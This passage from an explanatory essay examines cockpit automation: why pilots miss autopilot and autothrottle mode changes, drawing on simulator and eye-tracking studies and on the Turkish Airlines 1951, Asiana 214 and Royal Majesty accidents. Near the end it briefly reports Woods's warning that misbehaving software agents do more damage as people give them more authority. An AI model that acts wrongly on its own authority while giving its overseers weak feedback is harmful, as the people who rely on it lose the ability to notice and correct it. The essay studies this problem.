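Here $\hat p$ is 0.65, $n$ is 20, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent range, which gives about 43 to 82 percent. For the four pilots who described the abort correctly, the range is about 8 to 42 percent. The formula also assumes a random sample, but these pilots were paid volunteers who answered a notice or were approached by their airline's training department.

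Including six trainees could have made pilots in general look worse than they are. But Sarter and Woods found major differences between the groups on only three tasks, and neither the aborted takeoff nor the approach mode was among them.

Some features of the method are harder to allow for. One observer recorded everything live, with no video for anyone else to check, because asking for video would have put off pilots and their unions. Sarter and Woods criticize a well-known technique in which experimenters freeze a simulation and question the pilot, because pilots can infer from the questions what matters. Their own questions also gave some hints, as when three pilots remembered the autothrottle after being prompted. Some pilots might therefore have done worse in flight than in the experiment, while others might have been helped by cues from the aircraft.

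Sarter and Woods present the agreement between the three studies as a strength, and to some extent it is, because pilots described from memory the same difficulties that Sarter saw in training. The experiment is less independent, because its scenario was based on difficulties already identified. It could confirm that pilots had those difficulties, but it could hardly have shown that some other problem was more important.

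The scenario also concentrated on rare situations. A pilot may go years without having to abort a takeoff below 64 knots or leave an approach for traffic. Sarter and Woods chose such situations because ordinary flights seldom expose gaps of this kind, so surveys would miss them. This is a good reason to run the experiment, but it also means the percentages don't measure the chance of trouble on a normal flight.

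The results do support the narrower claim that trained pilots who handled routine tasks well had serious gaps in their understanding of the automation, and that many did not know it. In the debriefing, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." A pilot unaware of such a gap has no reason to study the manual or to watch the annunciator more closely at the critical moment.

Experienced pilots seemed to choose modes partly for how easy they were to follow. When they had to descend unexpectedly from 29,000 feet, 79 percent of them changed the stored plan and stayed in vertical navigation, whereas most of the trainees switched to level change. The experienced pilots explained that they had enough time at that altitude to reprogram the computer, and that moving between modes made it harder to keep track of which targets were active. At low altitude, where typing would have kept them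 from watching the flight, most of them preferred the simpler panel modes.

### More autonomy and authority

The 737-300 has a fairly early glass cockpit. The A320's automation has more autonomy, meaning it can do more without a new instruction, and more authority to override what the pilots have selected. Its alpha floor function is an example of both.

Sarter and Woods published two studies of A320 pilots under the title *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent*. The 1997 study again surveyed line pilots about automation surprises. In the 2000 study, pilots flew a complete flight in a full-mission simulator, which reproduces much more of the real work than the trainer used for the 737 experiment. Surprises and mode errors still occurred on the newer aircraft, but the errors had shifted toward failures to intervene, with pilots typically letting the automation continue with something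 they did not want.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reviewed research of this kind for the US Air Force and described a similar shift in general terms. As automation took over direct control of the aircraft, wrong control actions became less common and failures to act when necessary became more common. Olson gives no counts, and a shift of this kind could happen without pilots becoming any less careful. Suppose pilots make $n_c$ inputs on a flight and get each one wrong with probability $p_c$. Suppose also that the automation does something requiring intervention on $n_o$ occasions, and that pilots fail to intervene with probability $p_o$. The share of errors that are omissions is then

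$$\frac{p_o n_o}{p_o n_o + p_c n_c}$$

Automation that does more on its own reduces $n_c$ and may increase $n_o$, so the share of omissions rises even if both probabilities stay the same. A rising share is evidence that the pilot's job has changed, but alone it is weak evidence about vigilance.

A failure to intervene can also have several causes. Olson uses a scheme by Thomas Sheridan that divides supervisory control into planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening and learning from what happened. To intervene successfully, a pilot has to notice the problem, diagnose it and find a remedy that the automation will accept. Disconnecting all the automation is not always an option. Olson gives the example of a landing in very low visibility, which a pilot cannot fly by hand.

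The question about the approach mode matters because counting omissions does not separate pilots who missed a mode change from pilots who noticed it but could not get out of the mode, and the two groups need different help. Gopujkar at Bangalore had noticed the mode and named it. On a flight recorder, the seven pilots who knew no way out of the approach mode might have looked the same as pilots who had not noticed anything wrong.

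Automation sometimes uses its authority without changing mode. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes an aircraft with uneven lift, perhaps because of ice or engine trouble. The autopilot compensates by moving the controls further and further, and the aircraft keeps flying normally until the autopilot nears its limit. The crew then has to take over suddenly, in the worst conditions, with little idea of what has been happening. A human pilot would probably have mentioned that the controls were getting heavy.

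### How surprises develop and when they go sour

Woods and Sarter bring together the results of these studies with interviews and incident reports. They write that the potential for surprise is greatest when three factors come together:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the crew.
- The crew has gaps in its understanding of how the automation works in different situations.
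- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

The vertical speed protection fits all three. The change follows from a selection made some time earlier, 11 of the 20 pilots in the experiment could not say that it would occur, and the main sign is a change of text on the annunciator. But a surprise does not require all three. When pilots entered a target and forgot to engage a mode, the automation did nothing, and they were still surprised. Gaps in understanding and weak feedback seem to be enough to cause a surprise, and independent action by the automation makes the problem worse.

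According to Woods and Sarter, crews who have lost track of the automation generally discover this from the aircraft's behavior, and rarely from the displays that show the automation's state. For example, they notice that the aircraft has flown through the altitude where it should have leveled off. By then they have less time to recover.

Woods and Sarter call the dangerous version of this a "going sour" accident, an idea from earlier research on operating room incidents. It begins with a minor problem from which the crew could easily recover. The people and the automation together turn it into a serious hazard through a series of small errors, omissions and misunderstandings. One reason they give is that the more unusual the situation, the more a crew has to monitor, remember and discuss, and a complicated interface adds its own demands at the same time.

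Woods and Sarter suggest identifying such accidents by whether reviewers say afterwards that all the necessary data was available and wonder why nobody put it together. This test is weak because, with hindsight, reviewers could say the same about a great many accidents, including some that had nothing to do with automation. It also does not identify what caused the accident.

In full-mission simulations, Sarter and Woods directly observed breakdowns between crews and automation. They say that in operational experience such breakdowns happen occasionally, mostly without significant consequences, and that only a few contribute to accidents. They give no rate for any of these, and they leave it to future data to show whether "going sour" accidents are a growing part of the risk.

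The 737 questionnaire does not give a reliable rate of uncommanded transitions. The respondents had flown roughly 125,000 hours on the aircraft between them and sent in 28 reports of such transitions, or about one per 4,500 hours. But they reported only what they remembered and thought worth writing down, and a pilot who missed a change completely would have had nothing to report. The 752 pilots who did not respond may have had fewer surprises, or may have been too busy to reply. To find a real rate, someone would have to observe ordinary flights and count the mode changes that pilots failed to notice, including those that did no harm.

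Woods and Sarter think that "going sour" accidents are rare partly because pilots are good at working around the automation. Airlines restrict the use of some features, crews keep to modes they know, and pilots write their own guides to the system. But this gives pilots little practice with the rest of the automation. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that courses cover a basic set of modes and that pilots learn the others on the job, while airlines are under pressure to shorten the courses further. A pilot may therefore first encounter a difficult mode when a flight is already going badly.

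Not all manufacturers accepted this diagnosis. Woods and Sarter quote a 1997 Airbus presentation, which held that clear misuse of automation had contributed to crashes of "trouble free aircraft". They reply that blaming either the pilot or the machine misses how the two work together. The simulator results give this reply some support, because individual carelessness is a poor explanation for a gap that 13 of 20 trained pilots shared. The results do not settle whether the airline should have taught the autothrottle better or Boeing should have designed it differently.

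## Why pilots miss the announcement of a mode change

Gaps in a pilot's knowledge would matter less if pilots read every mode change off the display, since nearly all uncommanded changes appear there. But for the text on the flight mode annunciator to be of any use, a pilot has to look at it, read it, work out what the new mode will do, and act in time. The chance that all four happen is

$$P = p_{\text{look}} \cdot p_{\text{read}} \cdot p_{\text{understand}} \cdot p_{\text{act}}$$

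where each factor is the chance of completing that step after completing the ones before it. If each factor is 90 percent, $P$ is only about 66 percent. Pilots can also learn of a change in other ways, for instance by noticing that the aircraft has stopped descending. So $P$ is the chance that the annunciator does its job, and the crew's chance of coping may be higher.

Rosenkrans quotes a 2004 paper by Boeing researchers that says pilots fail to detect 30 to 40 percent of annunciated mode changes, even though a green box briefly highlights each one. He also describes a simulator experiment, reported in 1995, in which researchers changed the vertical mode without any command from the pilot. The annunciator showed each change normally, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path. Because the sample was so small, the 95 percent Wilson interval for that proportion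 is wide, at about 65 to 99 percent. The result doesn't show which step failed, because a pilot who never looked at the annunciator and a pilot who read it but didn't know how to respond would both have left the path.

### Pilots look where they expect a change

The annunciator holds a few abbreviations, and for long stretches of a flight they stay the same. Pilots also have to watch the speed, the altitude, the map and the engines. Suppose a pilot glances at the annunciator at random moments, on average once every $T$ seconds, and the highlighting lasts $d$ seconds. The chance of at least one glance while the highlighting is on is

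$$1 - e^{-d/T}$$

The FAA's guidance to manufacturers gives ten seconds as an example of a suitable duration for the box around a new mode's text. A pilot who glances at the display at random times, on average every 30 seconds, would then catch 28 percent of the changes. To catch 60 to 70 percent, which is what the Boeing figure implies, the pilot would have to glance every 8 to 11 seconds on average for the whole flight. Pilots seem unlikely to do this. They probably catch as many changes as they do because they look at the right moment, or because something in the aircraft's behavior makes them look. After the box disappears, the new text stays on the display, but a pilot has to remember the old text to notice the change.

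In *What's it doing now?* (2000), Randy Mumaw, a human factors specialist at Boeing, similarly says that monitoring is closely tied to knowledge of how the system behaves. A pilot who knows that the aircraft is about to capture its target altitude looks for the capture mode. A pilot who doesn't know that vertical speed mode can give way to a speed protection has no reason to look when it does, and may not understand the abbreviation if they do look. The same gap in knowledge lowers both $p_{\text{look}}$ and $p_{\text{understand}}$, so the annunciator gives the least help to the pilots who most need it.

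Expectation can also mislead pilots when a mode change fails to happen. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed far off course. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, thinks one likely reason for the loss is that the pilots did not recognize that their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode instead of changing to navigation mode. The box that highlights a mode change is no help in such a case, because it does not appear when the mode stays the same. The pilots would have had to deliberately check the annunciator for the new mode.

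Mode changes are also easier to miss because many occur when the crew is busy. In cruise an aircraft may keep the same modes for hours, but a climb or an approach consists of short segments, many of which end with a mode change when the aircraft reaches an altitude, a speed or a radio beam. The crew is also talking to controllers, setting the flaps and running checklists at these times. At Bangalore the altitude capture coincided roughly with Fernandez's request for a new rate of descent.

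Mumaw also notes that pilots select modes on one panel but see which modes are active on a separate annunciator. Someone who has just pressed a button naturally assumes that the mode has engaged, and must look elsewhere to confirm it.

### Where twenty pilots looked

Mumaw's talk described an experiment that Boeing ran with NASA's Ames Research Center and with Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens, then at the University of Illinois. They wanted to know whether monitoring fails because pilots scan their instruments badly or because they don't know enough to expect mode changes.

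Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines took part, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that did not move, with an experimenter acting as the second pilot and a controller speaking from another location. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements and performance, and tested their understanding of the automation afterwards.

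Many of the events in the flight would be familiar to airline pilots. A controller changed the runway, which deleted the takeoff speeds the crew had entered. Later instructions took the aircraft off its stored route and altitude profile, and the pilot had to rejoin both. On the approach, the indication for the vertical beam disappeared, as it had in Sarter and Woods's experiment on the 737.

The researchers also displayed false mode text, twice for the pitch mode and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilots noticed. This is a clever test because the annunciator is the only direct evidence of the change. In an ordinary mode change the aircraft soon behaves differently, and a pilot might notice this without reading the text. But for the same reason the test is somewhat unfair. Pilots who missed the false text still had a correct idea of what the aircraft was doing, and those who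 saw it might have dismissed it because the other instruments contradicted it.

Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens presented results in 2001 and published a fuller analysis in 2007. Both seem to come from the same twenty pilots, so they should count as one experiment. The pilots watched basic flight parameters such as speed and altitude far more than the indications of what the automation was doing. They frequently failed to verify modes they had selected themselves and to notice automatic mode changes. In other cases they looked at the mode text but did not process it deeply enough to understand what it meant for the aircraft's behavior.

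The researchers found that pilots often didn't look at the mode announcement, partly because of gaps in their understanding and partly because the displays made the automation's activity hard to see. It is a little surprising that pilots didn't check even the modes they had selected themselves, since they knew a change was due. But a pilot who is sure that a button press has worked may see little reason to look.

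### Keeping track without the annunciator

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) also used eye tracking to study mode awareness, in complete crews. Airlines commonly ask pilots to read each mode change on the annunciator and call it out to the other pilot, but the crews in this study relied little on the annunciator and used various other strategies to keep track of the autopilot. They paid it especially little attention when they expected no change.

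In both experiments, pilots paid little attention to the annunciator. Sarter and her colleagues treat this as a monitoring failure, whereas Björklund and her colleagues describe pilots who follow the automation by other means. For example, a pilot can see the aircraft level off at 10,000 feet and infer that altitude hold has engaged.

Inferring the mode from the flight parameters works well when different modes make the aircraft do visibly different things, but badly for vertical speed mode and open descent. These can look alike for some time, as they did at Bangalore until the speed fell below the target. A pilot can usually see what the automation is doing now by watching the flight parameters, but the mode determines what it will do when conditions change.

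Eye tracking alone cannot show how much a pilot knows. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, point out that people can look at an indication without understanding it, and can be aware of information they have not looked at directly. They recommend adding other measures, such as what pilots report and which controls they move. A low count of glances at the annunciator is therefore good evidence about $p_{\text{look}}$ but rather weak evidence about mode awareness.

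Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. If each pilot independently missed 35 percent of mode changes, both would miss only about 12 percent. But it is doubtful that their misses are independent. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews and compared manual flight with flight on autopilot.

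| Average looking time (seconds) | Manual flight | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot, main flight instrument | 212.8 | 47.8 |
| Monitoring pilot, main flight instrument | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Flying pilot, navigation instrument | 18.0 | 52.5 |
| Monitoring pilot, navigation instrument | 36.4 | 50.5 |

In manual flight, the two pilots divided their attention very differently. With the autopilot on, both shifted their attention toward the navigation instrument and divided it in nearly the same way. Jarvis concluded that both pilots can have the same weaknesses in monitoring. The similar totals make it less likely that the monitoring pilot was covering what the flying pilot had stopped watching, though they do not prove that the two looked at the same thing at the same moment. If both pilots miss the same changes, the crew's rate stays close to 35 percent.

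### How often surprises happen on ordinary flights

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots about routine operations. When asked to describe the last time they had wondered something like "What is it doing now?", 180 could recall an event. Pilots averaged about three surprises a year. Accident reports and difficult simulator flights are a poor guide to how often such surprises happen.

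De Boer and Dekker (2017) reused the survey to compare two theories in *Models of Automation Surprise*. They report that 90 percent of the surprises did not lead to an undesired aircraft state, such as an unintended speed or altitude. Only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft. They estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

Many of the events were probably trivial. One pilot said the aircraft can turn back toward the start of an approach if the crew reprograms the approach while flying it. The pilot understood why and was surprised for only a fraction of a second.

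The median pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year come to roughly one every 110 flights. If a flight has ten annunciated mode changes and a pilot misses 35 percent of them, which is Boeing's figure for undetected changes, that pilot misses about 390 announcements for every surprise. The ten is a guess, and the Boeing figure may not carry over to ordinary flights, but the ratio would be large on any plausible numbers. Pilots seem to miss announcements often, usually without harm because the automation is doing what they want anyway.

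Few missed mode changes lead to accidents, so the habit of skipping the annunciator is hard to break. Only a small number of changes are dangerous, and pilots cannot learn to recognize them from experience alone if the changes they miss normally have no consequences.

Like the 737 questionnaire, the survey relied on volunteers and their memories, and it could not count mode changes that nobody noticed. The same researchers presented results of a survey on automation surprise at a conference in 2014, so the data are probably at least twelve years old.

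More recent evidence is mostly expert judgment. Barshi, who works at NASA and holds pilot qualifications on the A320 and the 737, wrote in 2024 that people "continue to struggle with the supervisory role", especially with stepping in at the right time. *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring* (2024), from the pilots' federation IFALPA, called for a renewed focus on monitoring by both pilots. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) used a moving simulator to test whether pilots detect subtle control problems faster when they fly by hand. Specialists still consider monitoring a problem, but none of these sources gives a rate comparable with the Dutch survey's, so it is unclear whether surprises have become rarer.

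### Does "loss of awareness" explain anything?

Investigators often write that a crew in such an event lost situation awareness, meaning their grasp of everything relevant to the task. Mode awareness is the part that concerns the automation. Sidney Dekker, a co-author of both the Björklund experiment and the 2017 survey paper, has argued for two decades that saying a crew lost situation awareness explains very little.

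In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel's (2004) main example of a folk model was complacency, the idea that automation makes people careless because it seldom fails. They argued that such explanations replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts. They also argued that these explanations cannot be falsified, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance.

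Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats a parody by the researcher John Flach in which a pilot lost situation awareness because he was complacent, and the evidence that he was complacent is that he lost situation awareness. Dekker argues that a "loss" of awareness is a judgment made afterwards by people who know more about the situation than the crew did at the time. With hindsight, an investigator can always find something the crew had not taken into account.

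He worries about blame as much as about science. He notes that 85 percent of Australian accident investigators' reports in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness, and he cites a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator who had "lost situation awareness" was therefore negligent. He believes that researchers who treat the term as harmless technical language have helped make such arguments possible.

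In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against the earlier criticism. According to them, many experiments show that researchers can measure all three through behavior, physiology and people's own ratings, and that the concepts are falsifiable and distinct from performance.

The 747 experiment supports their reply on an important point, because the researchers could find out whether a pilot had noticed a false annunciation while the aircraft was flying perfectly well. The evidence that the pilot was unaware did not come from a bad outcome, so it avoids the circular reasoning that Flach parodied. An accident investigator who has only the wreckage and the flight recorder usually can't make this check. If the only sign that a crew had lost awareness is that they crashed, saying they lost awareness adds nothing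 to the fact of the crash. Dekker's objection seems right about many investigations but wrong as a claim about the concept in general.

Loss of mode awareness is an incomplete explanation, even when researchers have measured it properly. It doesn't establish whether the pilot failed to look, misread the text or misunderstood the mode, or why.

### Two accounts of the cause

De Boer and Dekker's survey paper tries to decide between two explanations of why pilots miss mode changes. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute automation surprise to overtrust. As the automation keeps working, people become complacent, check it less and lose awareness of the situation. Rankin, Woltjer and Field describe a process of sensemaking, in which pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding and are surprised when the mismatch between the two becomes too large to ignore.

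| | Overtrust | Sensemaking | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after a surprise | May fall considerably | Need not fall | 59 percent reported no change, 9 percent a marked fall |
| Discovery | By an alert or the other pilot | By the pilot, as the mismatch grows | 89 percent noticed it themselves |
| Main cause | Too much trust, poor situation awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation in that context | 63 percent named a system malfunction |

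De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking account fits better on all three points. The first two results modestly favor it. However, people tend to remember problems they solved themselves, as De Boer and Dekker acknowledge, and ratings of trust given long after an event are weak evidence of how trust changed at the time. It is also debatable whether the overtrust account implies that pilots would learn of most surprises from alerts or colleagues.

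The third result is much weaker than it looks. De Boer and Dekker count reports of "system malfunction" as evidence that the pilots lacked knowledge, because certified aircraft systems rarely malfunction. They may well be right, but the pilots did not say that they lacked knowledge. If a report of broken equipment can count as proof of a misunderstanding, the explanation is difficult to falsify, and Dekker and Hollnagel had made the same criticism of complacency as an explanation.

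The percentages also use different bases. The 63 percent is a share of the 180 events, but the 12 percent the paper gives for too much trust is a share of the 315 causes the pilots named. Too much trust was a cause in 38 cases, or 21 percent of events. Lack of knowledge about aircraft systems is given as 19 percent. If that is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge.

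Eye-tracking experiments are a better way to separate the accounts. If overtrust is the main cause, pilots should check the automation less as their trust grows, in every phase of flight. If expectation and knowledge matter more, pilots should look at the annunciator when they think a change is due and neglect it otherwise. The Björklund experiment found something like the second pattern, and the gaps in understanding that Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens found are also consistent with the second account. De Boer and Dekker add that researchers have not established a strong link between infrequent monitoring and high self-reported trust. Overtrust may still contribute, because a pilot who trusts the automation completely will not expect surprises from it.

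Another reply to Dekker, *Broken components versus broken systems*, holds that systems rather than people lose situation awareness, which on this view is spread across both pilots and their equipment. Bangalore fits this rather well, since Gopujkar had named the mode aloud and the crew still did not advance the thrust levers in time.

Talking about lost awareness risks placing the fault in one person's head. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, still object to the widespread view of people as components of a work system. A failed component is easy to blame, and on the flight deck the law already makes the pilot in command answerable. If he missed a change that he had no reason to expect, on a display that highlighted it for ten seconds, saying that he lost awareness is true but makes the whole event sound like his doing.

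## Who has authority when the automation changes mode

The pilot in command answers for a mode change that he missed, even if the automation started it. Calling such a change a hidden transfer of authority makes a stronger claim, which has four steps:

1. The active mode fixes what the automation controls, by what means and within which limits.
2. The automation changed the mode without a pilot asking for it.
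3. The crew did not know, so they could neither approve the change nor reverse it.
4. The crew remained answerable for the flight.

If all four are true, a decision that belonged to the pilots has gone elsewhere and the responsibility has stayed with them.

The regulations settle who is answerable, and a flight recorder can usually show which modes were active, so the argument is about what "authority" means. American law gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft, and no change of autothrottle mode can alter that. The claim that a mode change transfers authority makes sense only for what Billings called effective authority, meaning what the pilots can actually decide at that moment. A reasonable test is whether their settings still affect what the aircraft does, and whether they know enough to see when those settings need changing.

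### Responsibility without authority

Woods first wrote about this problem in 1986, in connection with expert systems, programs that diagnose faults from data a person types in. *Behind Human Error* cites that paper and a 1987 study by Roth, Bennett and Woods as sources for the responsibility-authority double bind. The program ran the diagnosis from the technician's readings, but the technician was still responsible for the repair.

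Calling the program's output "advice" did not help the technician much, because he could then be blamed for ignoring it when it was correct, for following it when it was mistaken, or for rightly distrusting it but failing to find the fault himself.

A second source, a 1993 study by Larry Hirschhorn, involves no computer. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the managers of a nuclear power plant told staff to follow all written procedures word for word, but the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers given a bad procedure had to either break the rules or do the job badly, and regulators could fine licensed staff personally for errors. The workers coped through what Hirschhorn called a covert work system, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

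According to Woods and his co-authors, there is limited but consistent evidence that when authority is split from responsibility, people cope worse with surprises that the planned routines do not cover.

Pilots who miss a mode change have permission to act but don't know there is anything to do, whereas Hirschhorn's workers knew what they wanted to do but lacked permission. Extending the double bind to these pilots is fair only if lacking information can deprive someone of authority as effectively as lacking permission. Three accidents give some idea of when it does.

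### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul stalled on its approach to Amsterdam and hit a field about 1.5 kilometers short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat, on his 17th supervised flight with passengers. The captain was also his instructor, and another pilot sat behind them as a safety observer. The official report is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

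The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one read −8 feet without registering a fault. The autopilot in use relied on the right one, which was working, but the autothrottle used the left one regardless of which autopilot was flying. This arrangement was carried over from the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's side.

When the flaps are out and the radio height is below 27 feet, the autothrottle closes the throttles for touchdown. Boeing calls this mode "retard flare". The aircraft was at 2,000 feet when the crew selected vertical speed mode to start down toward the glide path, the radio beam that leads to the runway. The autothrottle should have gone on holding the selected speed. It went into retard flare instead. In the earlier notation, the next mode depends on measurements of the aircraft's state, written $\hat{x}_t$,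 and not on the true state $x_t$:

$$m_{t+1} = f(m_t, u_t, \hat{x}_t)$$

The mode logic $f$ worked as programmed, but its input was wrong by about 2,000 feet.

| Seconds from stall warning | Event |
|---|---|
| About −100 | Aircraft leaves 2,000 feet. About two seconds later the annunciator shows RETARD and thrust goes to idle. |
| −61 | Aircraft reaches the glide path at about 1,300 feet. |
| −37 to −30 | Crew extends the flaps fully and selects 144 knots for landing. |
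| −24 | Speed falls below 144 knots at about 750 feet. |
| −9 | The box around the airspeed turns amber and flashes. |
| 0 | Stall warning at about 460 feet and 107 knots. |
| +3 | A pilot disconnects the autothrottle, with the levers at idle. |
| +9 | The levers go fully forward, too late. |

In speed mode, thrust depends on the gap between the selected speed and the actual speed. In retard flare it is simply

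$$T = T_{\text{idle}}$$

whatever speed the pilots select. When the crew selected 144 knots, about half a minute before the stall warning, that setting had no effect on thrust. They were giving instructions to a system that was no longer using them. This is the best evidence in any of the three accidents that effective authority had left the pilots.

A second loss of control occurred when the stall warning went off. The first officer seems to have pushed the thrust levers forward within a second, but the captain then took over the controls and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. In the usual mode for that phase of flight, the levers would have stayed where the first officer put them. Seven seconds passed before anyone moved them forward again. Meanwhile, the autopilot had been raising the nose to stay on the glide path, so it and the autothrottle were working against each other.

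The only indication that the autothrottle was in the wrong mode was the word RETARD on both pilots' displays. There were more signs that the altimeter was faulty. Landing gear warnings sounded several times during the descent, the flight director bars vanished from the captain's display, and the safety pilot remarked that they had a radio altimeter failure. The captain agreed. The crew knew that the instrument was faulty, but they did not know that the autothrottle depended on it. No manual or training course for 737 pilots mentioned the connection.

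The crew did not notice the mode change for about 100 seconds. For roughly the first 75, idle thrust was what they wanted, because they were above the glide path and had to lose height and speed. For the remaining 25 seconds they needed more thrust, but the engines stayed at idle. The board could not say why nobody noticed the falling speed, though the pilots were reading the landing checklist and the safety pilot was passing a message to the cabin crew.

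The board attributed the accident to several causes. Air traffic controllers had turned the aircraft onto its approach so close to the runway that it had to intercept the glide path from above, which hid the fault. In 2004 Boeing had reviewed two events in which the same mode engaged at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and had decided that pilots would get enough warning to step in. The board thought Boeing and the FAA could have recognized a safety risk. It also concluded that the crew failed to monitor the speed and carried out the stall recovery badly.

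The board found that the crew could not have been expected to work out the danger from the signs they had. It also found that the captain should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet, because the checklist was unfinished and the engines were at idle. These findings are compatible because a captain can follow the 1,000-foot rule without understanding the autothrottle. The captain was only partly in a double bind, since he had full authority to break off the approach and doing so would have removed the danger.

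However, the board added that many crews land from approaches that break the same rule. If this crew had landed, probably nobody would have criticized the captain. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney in which anesthesiologists rated identical care as substandard when the patient had come to harm and as acceptable when the patient had not. Woods and Cook also argue that the search for causes tends to stop at the person closest to the failure who could have acted differently. The Dutch investigators went further. They had commissioned a separate study of the crew's behavior, Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), and its criticism of hindsight may have influenced their own.

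### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, found no fault in the aircraft.

The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777, with an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high, so he selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. Because the altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, the automation started a climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. Pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not move the levers or control speed. This was an indirect transition, since he had moved the levers only to stop the climb.

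The annunciator showed HOLD, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change, and for about a minute they didn't realize that nothing was controlling the speed. At 500 feet the speed was passing through the correct 137 knots, but the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was sinking much too fast, so the crew should have broken off the approach. They realized they were low and slow at about 200 feet and started a go-around below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

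The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, monitored the speed poorly and started the go-around late. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the automation, Boeing's inadequate description of it and shortcomings in the airline's training.

This accident fits the four steps badly because authority over the speed passed, if anything, from the automation to the pilot. He took hold of the thrust levers himself, the autothrottle stopped controlling them, and he did not know that the speed was now his to manage. Unnoticed mode changes can evidently move a task in either direction, and this one was dangerous because the crew were wrong about who was controlling the speed.

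### Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour, its GPS antenna cable came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signals and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position and the ship's heading and speed, without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position as if it were a satellite fix.

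The NTSB found that the ship ran aground near Nantucket about 34 hours later, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The error grew by an average of only half a mile per hour, which is hard to notice from the bridge. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver did indicate the change, with an alarm that lasted about one second and then two small abbreviations, DR for dead reckoning and SOL for solution, beside a position that otherwise looked normal. Several watches of officers plotted that position on their charts without noticing the change. They had another radio navigation system to check against but did not use it properly, and the second officer did not act on several late signs that the ship was off course. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them in it, flaws in the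 design of the bridge system and procedures, and the second officer's inaction. Design and training are part of the probable cause here, whereas in the Asiana report they are contributing factors.

The autopilot steered the ship both before and after the cable came loose, so no decision changed hands, but the evidence behind the steering got worse. The officers had delegated steering on the understanding that the autopilot had an accurate position, and they lost the basis for that delegation without knowing it.

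### Wrong, strong and silent

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes the general form of these accidents. It starts from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Such a machine takes actions that suit its model but are wrong for the actual situation. A clear example is an autothrottle that closes the throttles at 2,000 feet as if the aircraft were touching down.

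Dekker and Woods call automation "strong" when it has a great deal of authority to act on its own, and "silent" when it gives weak feedback, which Woods and Sarter had already listed among the factors behind automation surprises. They add that such automation is often difficult to direct, so people who notice a problem struggle to make it do what they want. Their main example is MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX that many pilots had not been told about. It pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

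Dekker and Woods also object to the defense that "the automation did not fail". This defense counts only the control software as automation, leaving out the sensors that feed it and the displays people use to supervise it. By that definition, the autothrottle at Amsterdam did not fail either. They want manufacturers to treat misbehavior by strong and silent automation as a top-level hazard in every safety analysis, even when nobody expects a particular part to break. Woods (2025) extends the argument to AI, warning that misbehaving software agents will do more damage as people give them more authority.

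Dekker and Woods call the risk inescapable and say that incidents occur regularly. They give examples but no rates, so their paper cannot show how the harm compares with the accidents that strong automation prevents. The Amsterdam crash they cite is not entirely independent support, because Dekker took part in that investigation. Their distinction between strong and silent automation is still useful because it separates two problems for pilots. Strong automation can overrule their settings, while silent automation leaves them unaware that the settings are no longer in effect.

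### Did the crew delegate the decision?

One reply to the transfer argument is that the pilots handed over the decision themselves when they engaged the autothrottle and all the logic Boeing had programmed into it. A captain who tells the first officer to descend also authorizes the small choices involved, and it would be odd to say that the first officer takes authority from the captain with each one.

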